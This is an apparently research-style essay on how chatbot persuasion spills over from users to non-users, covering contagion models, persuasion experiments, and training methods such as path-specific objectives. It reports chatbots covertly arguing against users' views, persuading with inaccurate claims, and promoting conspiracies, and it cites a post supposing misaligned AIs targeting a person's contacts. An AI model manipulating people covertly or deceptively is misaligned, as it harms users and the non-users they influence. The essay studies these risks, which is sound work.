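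There is some evidence on how thresholds differ between topics. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, draw on an earlier pair of survey experiments with human participants. In one, people chose between hypothetical policies on carbon capture; in the other, between messaging apps. The descriptions included the percentage of peers who supported each policy or of friends who used each app. From the choices, the researchers estimated each person's threshold for each option:

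τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ,

where U₀ is the value the person places on keeping things as they are, U_A is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the extra value the person gets as the share of adopters among their contacts rises from none to all. If τ is zero or less, the person adopts whatever others do. If it is 1 or more, they never adopt.

In the policy experiment, peer support was the least important of six attributes, with an average importance of 13%. For messaging apps, the share of friends using the app was the most important attribute. This difference makes sense because a messaging app is useless without friends on it, while a policy works the same way whoever supports it. Human thresholds also tended to cluster near the two extremes, where contacts make little difference. These results favour the view that influence fades for political opinions, although participants saw a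 percentage on a screen rather than hearing an argument from a friend.

### Who the user's friends are

Other sources compete with the people a chatbot has persuaded. Suppose each person at the table will back the charge if at least half of their sources do, and each also reads two newspapers that oppose it. The person next to the persuaded pair then has two sources out of six in favour instead of two out of four, which is too few, so the cascade never starts.

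Friends also tend to be like-minded. This keeps them within each other's confidence radius, but it leaves the chatbot less to change. A friend whose support is already at 95 on a 100-point scale can move up by at most 5 points. The people with the most room to move often disagree with the user too much to listen anymore.

Many of a user's friends may also use the chatbot. If 30% of a town uses it and users mix freely with everyone else, 70% of a user's contacts are non-users. If users mostly know other users, that share might be only 20%. Users can still influence one another, but less of that influence reaches non-users.

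When AI users mostly know each other, fewer non-users hear from any of them. But non-users on the edge of the group may hear from several users at once, which can start a cascade among people who need to hear an opinion from several friends before adopting it. Whether this clustering protects non-users therefore depends on whether one persuaded friend is enough to influence them.

### Researchers who doubt large effects in practice

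The best-known doubts about AI influence concern the first step, from the AI to its own user. Felix Simon, who studies the societal impact of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that chatbots change people's minds in experiments. He thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects bottlenecks like these to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

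The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that ran some of the largest persuasion experiments, raises a similar doubt in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute reports that the most effective persuasion took place in long, information-dense conversations, and that it remains unclear to what extent people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and counts the cost of reaching people as well as the effect on those reached. Simon cites its estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also found that the traditional methods were much easier to scale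 up.

Simon and Sacha Altay made the wider case a year earlier in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), a review of AI's role in elections. They argue that voters have little attention to spare and rely on a few trusted sources for political news. They also point to the poor record of mass persuasion. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on general-election votes, and an eight-month campaign that showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 ads each had minimal impact. Part of their evidence comes from the 2024 elections, when people used AI less than they do now and the models were weaker. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information.

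The bottlenecks Simon names limit an AI's influence on the person it is talking to. Nearly all the evidence in the review also concerns people whom a campaign or an AI reaches directly. Extending the argument to non-users is therefore an inference, and it works better for some parts of the argument than for others.

Of the reasons to think AI's influence is limited, people's resistance to changing their minds applies best to non-users. The review cites research on social learning in which people consistently favoured their own intuitions and experience over what others told them, even when they had no reason to think themselves more reliable. These studies were of influence between humans, so they apply to someone who hears an AI's claim from a relative as much as to the relative who used the AI.

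The argument that AI has limited influence because few people give it their attention applies only partly to non-users. If few people have long political conversations with chatbots, few can pass on an opinion changed by one. But a woman who does change her mind this way already has the attention of her brother, who doesn't use AI. AI-edited posts also reach readers without anyone seeking out a persuasive conversation.

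Simon and Altay doubt that AI can make a source seem more trustworthy, and note that repetition stops working when people distrust the source. But a non-user hears the chatbot's argument from a friend and may trust it for that reason, so trust may actually help AI influence reach non-users.

### Small steps and tipping points

A confidence radius offers little protection against a source that moves people gradually. Suppose the user at 0.5 and her friend at 0.4 talk after every chat, and the chatbot shifts her by 0.05 in each of four chats instead of by 0.2 at once. The first chat moves her to 0.55, and she and her friend then meet at 0.475. After the next three chats, they meet at 0.5, 0.525 and 0.55. The gap between them is never more than 0.15, so he never stops listening. He ends up 0.1 above where he would have been without the chatbot, whereas the single shift of 0.2 left him 0.05 below.

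This requires someone to use the system repeatedly, and a stubborn friend would drift back towards his starting opinion. Writing assistants work in a similar way, since they tilt each post a little. But the simulated readers in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* had no confidence radius, and a real reader with a narrow one might ignore an edit that reverses a post's position.

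Thresholds can also turn a very small direct effect into a large spillover. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must act before they do. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act. If a chatbot then made that person slightly bolder, lowering their threshold back to 1, they would act and the other 98 would follow.

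Real thresholds are unlikely to be spaced so neatly, and in another crowd the same nudge would do nothing. But the example shows that a small average effect in experiments on individuals does not rule out sudden spread.

An AI could also create the clusters itself. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about hypothetical future systems, suggests that such an AI could target a person and also their allies, constituents and social media feeds. A non-user would then hear the same view from several contacts at once, which is what complex contagion requires. The post argues for this possibility but does not test it.

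### AI agents that adopt early

Feng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could spread a contagion further by joining the network. They gave five language models the same choices about energy policies and messaging apps that the human participants had faced. They told each model to impersonate particular participants, using details such as age, education and income.

All five models had lower thresholds than the humans in both experiments. In the policy experiment, peer support had an average importance of 51% for GPT-3.5 and between 24% and 32% for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models, compared with 13% for humans. The figure for GPT-5 mini was only 12%, but its choices still responded more strongly than the humans' to each increase in peer support. The result held when the researchers varied the prompts.

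The researchers then simulated the spread of 36 policies and 36 apps through 18 friendship networks from a 1990s survey of American school pupils. They assigned human thresholds to some members and AI thresholds to the rest, and started each simulation with 1% of members as adopters. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of the network and the first adopters were chosen at random, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and 2.22 times as many members switched to a new app. In the model, agents that adopt early raise the share of adopters their human neighbours see, which pushes some of those neighbours over their thresholds.

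These totals count agents and humans together, so they don't show how many more humans adopted. Suppose half the members of an all-human network support a policy. If agents that all support it replace a random fifth of the members, total support rises from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, even if no remaining human changes their mind. The agents' own adoption could therefore account for the whole factor of 1.14. It could account for the factor of 2.22 only if fewer than about 14% of people switched apps in the all-human network.

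The simulation also differs from a chatbot persuading its user, because its agents make decisions in people's place and don't argue with anyone. The simulated humans give an agent's adoption the same weight as a friend's, but Feng and colleagues note that real people might give it less weight, or more where they rely on algorithms. If they give it less, an easily persuaded agent would influence its human neighbours less than it does in the model.

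## The view that a penalty should limit the system rather than measure its effects

Whether a chatbot's influence grows or fades as it spreads depends on how stubborn people are, whom they listen to and how many friends it takes to convince them. Designers seldom know these things for a given topic, and this view holds that safety shouldn't depend on knowing them. Instead, designers should restrict what they train the system to pursue and what it may write, and leave estimates of non-users' opinions out of its score.

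A non-user's opinion is a poor training signal because it arrives late and is noisy. Suppose a chatbot shifts non-users' opinions by an average of 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, and survey answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers would need about 6,300 non-users in each of two groups, one in contact with users and one not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. That would still give them only an average for the whole system, but training requires a score for each answer.

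Designers could replace the survey with a model that predicts the shift, but the system could then raise its score by finding answers whose effects the model underestimates. Even an accurate penalty on every change in the brother's opinion would give the chatbot a reason to keep the woman quiet at dinner. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive to change preferences is often better, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear good arguments.

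Any influence a chatbot has on the brother's opinion also starts with text it wrote for somebody else. Designers can inspect that text and decide how to reward it without knowing that the brother exists.

### Removing the incentive to change opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a training method. They start from a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what and marks the system's actions and rewards separately from everything else. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that designers can read from such a diagram what a system may have an incentive to control. In the dinner example, the chain is:

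chatbot's answer → woman's opinion → brother's opinion → later reward.

The last arrow exists if, for instance, the brother becomes interested and signs up for the chatbot himself. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The woman's opinion and the brother's both lie on such a path. If designers delete the first arrow, no path leads from the answer to either opinion, so the system no longer has an incentive to influence the woman or the brother.

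Deleting the arrow doesn't stop the chatbot's answers from affecting the woman. It changes how designers calculate the reward:

1. They decide which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and that deliberate action can easily harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest political beliefs as an example, partly because it may be unethical to rank people's political views at all.
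2. They choose a default action, such as a plain factual answer, and estimate how the delicate parts would develop after it.
3. They score every other action by the reward it would bring if the delicate parts had developed in that default way.

Ordinary training chooses the action a that maximises E[U(a, Z(a))], where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the delicate state that follows from a. Path-specific training maximises E[U(a, Z(ā))], where ā is the default action. Because Z(ā) does not depend on what the system does, the system can't raise its score by changing Z.

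In an example with invented numbers, a plain answer gets a user rating worth 5. A slanted answer gets a rating worth only 4, but it makes the woman an enthusiast who uses the chatbot more, which is worth 2, and her brother signs up, which is worth 3. The last row of the table covers a different case, in which the chatbot slants a post that the woman asked it to edit and her brother reads the post himself.

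| Chatbot's output | Rating | Later reward from her | Later reward from him | Ordinary score | Score with her opinion held at the default | Score with both opinions held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer or edit | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slanted answer | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Slanted edit of a post | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted answer by 9 to 5. Holding the woman's opinion at its default value also removes her brother's sign-up, because he would have had no enthusiast to listen to, and the plain answer wins. This isn't enough for the edited post, which reaches the brother without changing her opinion first, so designers must treat readers' opinions as delicate too. Farquhar and colleagues' method allows for this because it deletes arrows into the delicate state from the rest of the world as well as from the system's actions.

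The method differs from a side-effect penalty in how the system responds to changes it didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 10 for taking the short path and 1 for taking the long one, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. A path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a path-specific chatbot would adapt to a user who changed her mind after reading a newspaper, and would have no incentive to change her mind back. It could also benefit from an opinion it had changed by accident.

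Designers still need some estimate of the default opinions. The most principled approach is to simulate people's opinions under a trusted default system. Designers can also assume a rule for how opinions drift on their own, or assume that opinions stay at their current values. A poor estimate can lead to poor decisions, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's own action. This is an advantage over a penalty based on predicted shifts, where the system can exploit errors in the prediction.

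Experiments generally can't supply the estimate unless the effect takes a single step. Suppose a slanted answer makes the woman more likely to keep using the chatbot, and longer use then changes her opinion. The path-specific score combines her longer use after the slanted answer with the opinion she would hold if she had behaved as she would after the default answer. Nobody can observe the same person in both situations, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

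Designers also have to decide which beliefs count as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. A tutoring program is meant to change what pupils believe, so it would get no reward for teaching if its designers treated all beliefs as delicate.

### Short-sighted training

Designers can remove the later reward more simply by training the system to maximise only the immediate reward for each answer. Nothing the brother does after the dinner can then affect the score for the answer his sister received.

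Krueger and colleagues found that short-sightedness is hard to guarantee. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A short-sighted agent should therefore never cooperate. If an agent does cooperate, it is responding to an incentive that its designers meant to hide from it.

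Agents that learned by a basic method from their immediate rewards almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent still learned only from immediate rewards. The selection step favoured agents with a high reward at the end of each interval, which tended to be those that had cooperated earlier. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed even without a selection step. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

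A company could make the same mistake without using population-based training. If it trains a chatbot on single answers but keeps whichever version gains the most subscribers, it adds a selection step that rewards long-term influence. The new subscribers would include people like the brother.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It moves agents between copies of the environment so that a different agent collects the benefit of each investment. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of agents trained without selection, though in a few settings agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which isn't true of social networks, since a user in one copy may have a brother in another.

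### Influence that remains without an incentive

A system can change opinions even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not through random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think independently while many sources try to influence them, but they present this as a hypothesis.

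Their simulation did not meet the condition. They trained news recommenders on ten types of user, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as something the recommenders could try to influence. Path-specific training slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But interests drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused faster drift because they kept showing users the same topics.

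Other evidence supports this. The short-sighted recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated in 2022 also shifted users' preferences, though less than the long-horizon one did. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, language models changed the slant of posts when told only to improve the text and preserve its meaning.

An effect like this can be systematic even though the system gains nothing from it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. A recommender designed only to interest him will also radicalise him.

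Spillover makes stability harder to establish, because the whole population's opinions have to be stable as well as each person's. In Granovetter's imagined crowd, where each person acts once enough others have, making one person slightly bolder leads 98 others to act. A test on individuals could find that chance nudges do almost nothing to each person and still miss the effect on the crowd.

### Limits on what the system writes

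An AI system may still influence opinion after the incentive to do so is removed, so designers can restrict what it outputs. These limits apply to both conversations and edited posts, and designers can check them without asking people what they think of the congestion charge.

An accuracy rule is the simplest limit. It stops a chatbot from inventing a fall in pollution, and it protects the brother as well as his sister, because she can't pass on a false claim she never received. But an answer that lists four true benefits of the charge and one true drawback follows this rule and may still persuade her.

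A balance rule would cover that answer, but somebody has to define balance. Giving both sides equal space can exaggerate a weak case, and giving space in proportion to the evidence requires someone to judge the evidence. The rule suits writing assistants even less, because a person who asks for help writing a post against the charge doesn't want a neutral one.

Neutral text can also distort a debate. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote essays with or without access to a language model. In the trial, extensive AI use led to a 70% change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. If many people wrote this way, non-users would hear fewer committed arguments from either side, even though a balance rule would approve every essay. By contrast, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*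 (2026) found that AI help made people in the UK seem more opinionated when they wrote about politics. Designers therefore can't assume that assistants always distort opinions in the same direction.

For editing, a better rule would compare each text before and after and cap the average change in stance. A designer can test this on a sample of posts without any readers. But the right cap depends on spillover, since the network may enlarge or shrink that change. Without an estimate of spillover, designers would have to assume something close to the worst case, and a cap that strict might rule out a lot of useful editing.

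### Who is responsible for opinions that people pass on

Some people would object to counting all the remaining influence against the system. The woman weighed the chatbot's case against what she already knew and chose to repeat it at dinner. If her brother changes his mind, he does so partly because of her judgement. A penalty that attributes his whole shift to the chatbot treats her as if she had only relayed the message.

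Lawyers have long argued over the similar question of when a later person's choice relieves an earlier one of responsibility for the result. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential answer in *Causation in the Law*. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, summarizes their rule that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person means to exploit the situation and isn't working with the first. The House of Lords relied on this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*, which concerned a drug user who had injected himself. It held that a defendant does not cause another person's act if that person makes a voluntary and informed decision.

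Honoré also defended the rule on the ground that, without some limit on responsibility, nobody's achievements or failures would be distinctively their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a student who passes an exam, whose success would otherwise belong equally to every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible. The rule also seems to match how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that experimental psychology supports the weight Hart and Honoré gave to choice.

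The philosopher T. M. Scanlon applied a related idea to free speech. Under his "Millian Principle", the state may not justify restricting speech on the grounds that it harms people by leading them to hold false beliefs (MIT OpenCourseWare course notes). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* presents Scanlon's theory as a constraint on the state, which must justify its decisions in a way that respects citizens' autonomy. The theory is relevant to laws that would restrict chatbots' speech, but a company choosing what to reward in its own product isn't restricting anyone's speech by law.

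Hart and Honoré's rule also fits the dinner example poorly. The woman isn't exploiting a situation that the chatbot created, and she may not know that its answer was slanted, so her decision to repeat it may not have been fully informed. People who publish AI-edited text may think even less about what they pass on. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, participants disliked the idea that AI might distort their opinions, yet they accepted distorted text and passed up chances to correct it.

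The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the idea that an act must belong either to the person who performs it or to the person who prompted it. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he thought that the more expectable the later act is, the less likely it is to cancel the earlier person's responsibility, even if it is voluntary. The strength of the prompt also matters. In *Field*, a man spent months secretly drugging his victim to make him doubt his own sanity, then encouraged him to drink himself to death. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction even though the victim knew he was drinking whisky. A chat about a congestion charge is a far weaker prompt, which makes what the woman says at dinner more her own. But repeating a newly acquired opinion to one's family is highly expectable.

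Intention also affects responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the legal adage that intended consequences are never too remote, while responsibility for unintended ones usually depends on whether they were foreseeable. Farquhar and colleagues interpret their method, path-specific training, as producing an agent that does not intend to influence the delicate state. If they are right, the method weakens the case for blaming the system for what the brother thinks, but it does not make his change of mind less foreseeable to the company that deployed the system.

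A company can also foresee its effect on a crowd more accurately than its effect on any one person. Suppose a chatbot gives a million users the same slant on the congestion charge, and each user independently has a 1% chance of changing a relative's mind. The company could not predict which relatives would change their minds, but it could predict that about 10,000 would, and that the number would almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

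## How far AI systems shift their own users

Spillover begins when an AI system changes a user's opinion, so estimating it requires knowing how large that change is. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argues for a policy moves people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. When a chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of everyday use, the effect was about a tenth as large.

### One persuasive conversation

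Two large sets of experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the *Science* paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paired 76,977 UK adults with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The direct effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

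Opinions moved by 9.4 points on average across the conditions the researchers tested, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.1 points.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, some of which were false. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, and fact-checking software rated 16% of them, or about one, inaccurate. The most persuasive combination averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were rated inaccurate. Users can repeat these claims to other people whether or not their own change of opinion lasts.

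People who read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o, without any conversation, shifted their opinions by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the effect of talking to the same model. This result is relevant to AI-written posts, but the researchers had asked for a persuasive message, which is a much stronger influence than a post that an assistant has lightly edited.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, covered candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue, put the effect at 2 to 3 points, with larger shifts among people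 who had opposed the candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits. A congestion charge is probably more like the ballot measure than the presidential race, since most people have spent less time forming a view of it.

Some participants changed their intended vote as well as their rating. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that David Rand, a senior author of both papers, put the share at roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the US. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

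Much of the effect fades. About a third of it remained after a month in the US experiment, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British one. At those rates, a 9-point shift would fall to between 3 and 4 points.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as a press release from Nature Asia (2025) points out. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. This preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

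- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's attitudes differ. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

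The smaller, covert effect may be hard to distinguish from zero. If the study's groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow that margin. Even at the upper end of the margin, the covert effect would be well below that of the open conversation.

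Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This matches the earlier point by Chen and colleagues that people must receive a message before they can accept it.

The field experiment is consistent with the surveys' estimates of how much a conversation shifts attitudes. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, then 0.36 standard deviations is 9 points, close to the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found. It is still uncertain how many people ever have such a conversation. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered voters reported using AI chatbots for election information. Probably only some of them heard a sustained argument for one side.

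The covert chatbot may have achieved so little because it argued less, since it had to wait for the user to raise the policy. The open conversation also came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. Secrecy itself probably doesn't explain the difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, so a hidden argument should work at least as well as an open one, other things being equal.

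The covert chatbot tried to shift opinion on only one economic policy, which limits how far the result generalises. It would have had more opportunities on a subject that people often bring to a chatbot, such as their health. But unlike surveys, the experiment accounts for the fact that most conversations with a chatbot are about something other than the issue being studied.

Shortly before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong effects in studies do not carry over to the real world. He reasons that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, so its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This is a reasonable argument against 10-point shifts across whole electorates, but a weak one against a 1-point shift, which could decide a close race and would still be hard to distinguish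 from everything else that moves opinion during a campaign.

### Whether newer models persuade more

The models in the *Science* experiments date from May 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Across all of them, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the main stage of training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Later training by the developer could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same scale, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The March version also persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 did, which is thought to be considerably larger.

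Researchers have since tested later models, mostly in surveys:

- *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They outperformed campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.
- *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, in conversations about real UK petitions.
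- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, by Tadepalli's summary.
- The disclosure experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* ran in July 2026 with gpt-5.6-terra. It used issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively strong effects, so its results don't describe an average topic.

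A model's influence on its users also depends on which positions it will argue for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and instructing a model to give only accurate information made its case for a conspiracy much less effective. Such safeguards weaken some direct effects on users, which leaves less to spread to other people, but they wouldn't prevent a model from making an accurate, one-sided case for a policy such as a congestion charge.

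### Influence without a persuasive purpose

Most of this evidence comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. Users' opinions can also shift when they only want help with a task. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research finding that opinionated writing assistance changes both the views people express in their text and their attitudes afterwards. A neighbour who accepts a suggested sentence in favour of the congestion charge may come to agree with it. The "invisible neighbor" model leaves out this direct effect.

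Ordinary chatbot answers can have a slant too. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 167 people in five US states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each political question four times, twice with the chatbot's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two other language models then rated the partisan slant of every answer.

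Turning memory on changed ChatGPT's answers by more than they normally vary from one run to the next. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations, though a difference that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.07). These figures measure the slant of the answers, so they can't be compared directly with Kalla's, which measure changes in people's attitudes.

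If such answers do influence people, they would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The two groups might move further apart while the population's average opinion hardly changed. Spillover from one group would partly offset spillover from the other where the groups mix, but friends would reinforce the shift among people who mostly know their own side.

### Rare large shifts and common small ones

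On Kalla's yes-or-no question, one open conversation had 21 times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, so if about 5% of a population had the open conversation, the average change would be the same as if everyone used the covert chatbot. On the attitude scale, where the ratio is smaller, about 9% would need to have the open conversation. Even if the average changes were equal, the spillover to people who don't use AI could differ.

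Suppose a town of 10,000 has 3,000 chatbot users. The chatbot could shift all of them 1 point towards the congestion charge, or shift 150 of them by 20 points and leave the rest unmoved. Either way, the shifts total 3,000 points. If people simply average their opinions with one another and the chatbot affects a random sample of the town, everyone is expected to settle 0.3 points higher in both cases. The second case is less predictable because it depends more on whether the 150 include a popular teacher or the editor of the local paper.

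The versions can differ much more when people act only above a certain level of support. Suppose a user puts up a poster once her support reaches 60. The number of new posters then depends on where users' opinions were to begin with:

| Users' support beforehand | New posters if 3,000 shift by 1 point | New posters if 150 shift by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 30 | 30 |
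| All at 45 | 0 | 150 |
| All at 59.5 | 3,000 | 150 |

Small shifts in opinion matter most when many people are close to a decision. If most people are far from one, larger shifts matter more. If neighbours join in only after seeing posters from at least two of their four contacts, 150 posters placed at random would sway only about 13 people. With 3,000 posters, about 35% of people would have at least two contacts with posters.

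A large shift is also more likely to take a user beyond her friends' confidence radius, so they stop listening to her. Large shifts usually come from a single conversation, so they fade, whereas a chatbot that people use every week can keep influencing them.

The average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone moved a little, or that a few people who often discussed the policy moved a lot. Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for one, although neither was consistently more effective on average. To predict spillover, researchers need to know both the average shift and how shifts are distributed among users.

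## How much of a changed opinion people pass on

The best measurements of how much people pass on to others come from voting experiments that didn't involve AI. In these, people who lived together or were close friends passed on roughly half of an effect, and more distant friends passed on almost nothing. Experiments with AI have measured what users write, say or do afterwards, but not whether those users change the opinions of people around them.

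### Voting within a household

People who live together tend to vote alike, which could mean that they influence each other or only that similar people choose to live together. In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) used two field experiments to isolate the influence. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and spoke to whoever answered the door, urging that person to vote in some randomly chosen households and talking about recycling in the rest. Nickerson then compared turnout between the two groups among the people who had not come to the door.

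The recycling pitch served as a placebo. People who are at home and willing to talk to a stranger probably differ from people who aren't, and the people they live with may differ too. Somebody answered the door in both groups, so the only systematic difference between the groups was the message.

In both experiments, 60% of the increase in the likelihood of voting passed to the other member of the household. According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, turnout rose by 9.8 percentage points among people who heard the appeal to vote and by 6.0 points among their housemates. The second increase is 61% of the first, which agrees with the published result.

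This ratio may overstate the pass-on rate. Some of the people who answered the door would have voted anyway, so the canvasser did not change their behaviour, but they could still have prompted a housemate to vote by mentioning the visit. A housemate might also have overheard the canvasser. The 6.0 points include any influence of either kind.

Voting is also easier to pass on than an opinion. Nickerson's explanations for the effect include that a voter can offer a housemate a lift to the polling station, and that it is harder to stay at home when the other person is going. Neither requires anyone to win an argument, whereas the brother at the dinner table opposes the congestion charge, so his sister has to give him a reason to reconsider.

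### Close friends and distant ones

Robert Bond and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). They tested Facebook messages that encouraged people to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections, and checked the effect against public voting records instead of relying on what people said they had done.

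The researchers estimated that about 60,000 people voted because they received the message, and another 280,000 because their friends received it. Nearly all of the effect through friends passed between close friends, who were more likely to know each other in person. National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook* reports that the researchers defined close friends as the 20% with whom a user interacted most. Each close friend who received the message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Other friends made users more likely to click an "I Voted" button, but had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

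Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election, but separated two parts of the message. One was a banner at the top of the page, with a link to find a polling place and a button for telling friends "I'm a voter". The other was a set of news feed stories reporting that particular friends had voted. The researchers matched about 15 million users to voting records from 13 states.

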